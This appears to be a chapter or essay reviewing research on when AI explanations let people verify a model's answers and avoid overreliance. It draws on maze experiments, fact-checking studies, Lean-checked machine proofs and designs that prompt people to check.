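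Checking also has to be quick. Suppose solving a case takes ten minutes and the model is right 80% of the time. Someone who checks every answer and solves the cases the model got wrong spends an average of two minutes per case on solving, plus the time to check. This saves time only if a check takes less than eight minutes.

Two explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let people check the answer. Fok and Weld describe two models that both highlight text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, one answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence with his birthplace in a trusted source, so the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. The other labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but readers find this out only if they read the whole review.

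### The evidence from earlier studies

Fok and Weld classify 29 comparisons from 25 papers by whether the explanations let people verify the model's answer and whether people and the model together did better than either alone.

| Tasks | Comparisons | Allowed verification | Complementary performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting income, rearrest, apartment prices or fraud; spotting fake reviews; classifying images; and others | 21 | No | No |
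| Judging sentiment; LSAT logic questions; classifying images with the help of similar examples | 3 | No | Yes, but also without explanations |
| Trivia; questions answered from Wikipedia; mazes; two sets of multiple-choice questions | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The top row includes the apartment, bird and early fraud experiments from previous sections. The middle row includes the work of Bansal and colleagues. Fok and Weld mark these three comparisons with a star because people achieved complementary performance equally well when they saw only the model's answer and confidence, so the result can't clearly be credited to the explanations.

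The match between the last two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves in a review of results already public, and the table has no separate measure of verifiability, such as how long a check takes. The argument becomes circular if people call an explanation verifiable because it helped.

The table classifies written explanations for LSAT questions as not allowing verification. Yet ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students with such questions in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. A defender of the theory could reply that these particular explanations did allow verification, but if defenders can always reply this way, no result could contradict the theory.

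A fair test has to set how easy the answer is to check before anyone measures people's decisions. Fok and Weld suggest a test in which a person must decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They predict that highlighting a path to one exit won't produce complementary performance, because the person can't compare it with paths to the others, but that highlighting the shortest paths to all three will.

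### Mazes with cheap and costly checks

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they varied how much effort checking took. Across five studies, 731 online participants worked on mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was right. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy, and some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

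| Change | Size of maze | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze instead of small, no path shown | 25 × 25 instead of 10 × 10 | Rose |
| Highlighted path added | 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Path highlighted instead of written out | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | 50 × 50 | Fell |

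A path saves people a lot of work in a large maze but little in a small one, where they can find the exit almost as quickly as they can check the path. The written version of the path ("left, up, right") contained the same information, but readers had to trace it through the maze step by step, and they overrelied about as much as people who saw no path. A complete certificate is therefore of little use if it is tedious to check.

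In an exploratory version, the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw this version, and a real system that could mark its own errors so clearly could correct them.

The last study measured how much people valued the paths. Participants could choose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer for a maze with a path. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

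These results support the theory under favourable conditions. The simulated AI's path crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong and never when it was right, so participants could use the path to tell whether the answer was correct. Real explanations are less reliable checks. In the arithmetic experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, for example, invalid reasoning often ended in a right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the stakes were low, that some participants enjoyed the mazes, and that explanations such as SHAP values don't necessarily show whether a prediction is true.

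### Partial evidence

Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. But models often make errors for plausible reasons, and a highlight won't reveal those errors. The diagnosis may also be right even when the highlight is wrong, so the doctor still has to examine the scan from scratch.

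No explanation can prove some predictions, such as a bank's prediction that a loan applicant will default, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Two applicants with identical records could receive the same prediction, and one might repay while the other defaults. Fok and Weld object to calling reliance "appropriate" whenever the advice turns out to be right, because the same decision would then be appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other. They would ask whether the loan officer had reason to expect the model to do better than the officer would alone. The officer can at least check the inputs, for instance by looking for the two late payments in the applicant's bank statements.

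Factual claims are harder to check than maze solutions but easier to check than loan predictions, because documents often provide evidence for or against a claim without settling it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims each, with a language model's verdict, its stated certainty and two evidence documents they could open on the same page. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. Participants could use the verdict or do more research.

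Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. The gap is large, but rejecting a verdict was easy because participants didn't have to find the right answer. All of them could also open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to having that access.

Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of decisions, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, a far larger share than usually open a chatbot's links. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking, since 83% of the group without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with explanations.

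A study included as a chapter in Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found that people who used the evidence more often tended to report less trust in the system (correlation −0.29), while those who used its explanations more often tended to report more trust (0.26). These correlations are weak, and they concern trust, not how often people followed the system's advice. They also don't show that reading evidence lowers trust. One participant described distrust coming first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

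In another experiment, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (*PaperTrail*, 2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit text that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions. One interface let them click through to the source passages. The other also showed which of the model's claims the papers supported and what the model had left out. With this more detailed evidence, participants trusted the model less on average (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2) but kept about as much of its text. They also found the second interface harder to use.

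Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that participants were short of time and had to learn an unfamiliar tool. This explanation fits the maze results, because rewriting a passage takes work even after someone has spotted an unsupported claim. But the study measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes were needed, and someone who checks a correct sentence has no reason to change it.

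### When faithfulness still matters

Fok and Weld limit their argument to people who decide individual cases and accept that explanations may be more useful for debugging or auditing a model. For example, the asthma graph in the pneumonia study could reveal a dangerous rule only because it described the model faithfully.

The loan applicant also needs a faithful explanation to contest the refusal, one that shows which data the bank used and how. A convincing argument based on other data would only mislead the applicant.

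This is compatible with Fok and Weld's view of single decisions. Someone who follows a path through a maze can see for themselves that it reaches the exit, even if the model found the exit in another way. A list of important inputs doesn't let them check the answer. It is useful only as a description of the model, so it has no value if it is unfaithful.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now has a large-scale example of an opaque model producing output that people can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Readers therefore know very little about how the model found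 the others.

For many of the results, they don't need to know. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language and program for checking mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, introduced in 2013, addresses a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

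A Lean proof works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or a model writes the proof in the same language.
3. A small core program checks that every step follows from the rules and from earlier results. It rejects the proof if any step fails.

Anyone with the files can repeat the check on their own computer, without access to the model. As with the maze, only a successful check is conclusive. If Lean rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true.

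Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. The twin prime problem, for example, is whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. One way to state this is "for every number *N*, there is a prime *p* greater than *N* such that *p* + 2 is also prime". If someone leaves out "greater than *N*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *N*. Lean would correctly accept a proof of that statement, but the proof wouldn't settle the original problem.

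A mathematician who knows both the subject and Lean therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original problem. This should take much less work than reading the proof, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of OpenAI's results match the original problems.

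Results without complete Lean code need checking in the traditional way. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, and Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits the people whose arguments it uses. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in an earlier release, in August, of 249 pages of formal proof.

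*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) makes the broader objection that mass-produced proofs separate solving a problem from understanding it, and use up the limited attention of human readers. DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued almost fifty years ago that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. The objection is serious if the aim is understanding, but someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can still rely on a Lean proof once the statement has passed inspection.

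### Designs that make people check

Even an easy check doesn't help if people skip it. Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept the advice, for example by delaying the explanation or asking for their own answer first. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often, but also right advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which makes it hard to get people to adopt them.

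People who answer before seeing the model's advice have something to compare it with. In the apartment experiments, when people priced each apartment first, seeing the model's weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. But people can also find it hard to give up their first answer.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both effects in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end, better than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking a right AI answer when there was one. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time.

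Teams did much worse when one of the AI systems agreed with their wrong answer, failing to adopt a right answer from the other system 64.5% of the time. When the players and an AI system disagreed, the system's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. Teams switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. Fok and Weld would expect this, because players could compare the clues with the proposed answer. But all the teams answered first, so we can't tell from the tournaments how much answering first helped, and the systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

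In a more radical design, the system presents evidence for and against each option but recommends none, so the person has to decide. Fok and Weld think this could stop people from settling on the model's answer too early, but note that forcing people to engage slows them down, takes more effort and leaves them less satisfied. The design may not improve accuracy either. Bansal and colleagues found no improvement when they showed people reasons for a second answer.

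The usual measure of success leaves out this extra time and effort. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note that a person and a model can achieve complementary performance by a tiny margin, after much extra work, or while both remain inaccurate. They propose that researchers report the gain together with the effort it required. For example, if deciding first adds five minutes to every loan application and prevents one wrong decision in 100, bank staff spend more than eight extra hours for each error they prevent.
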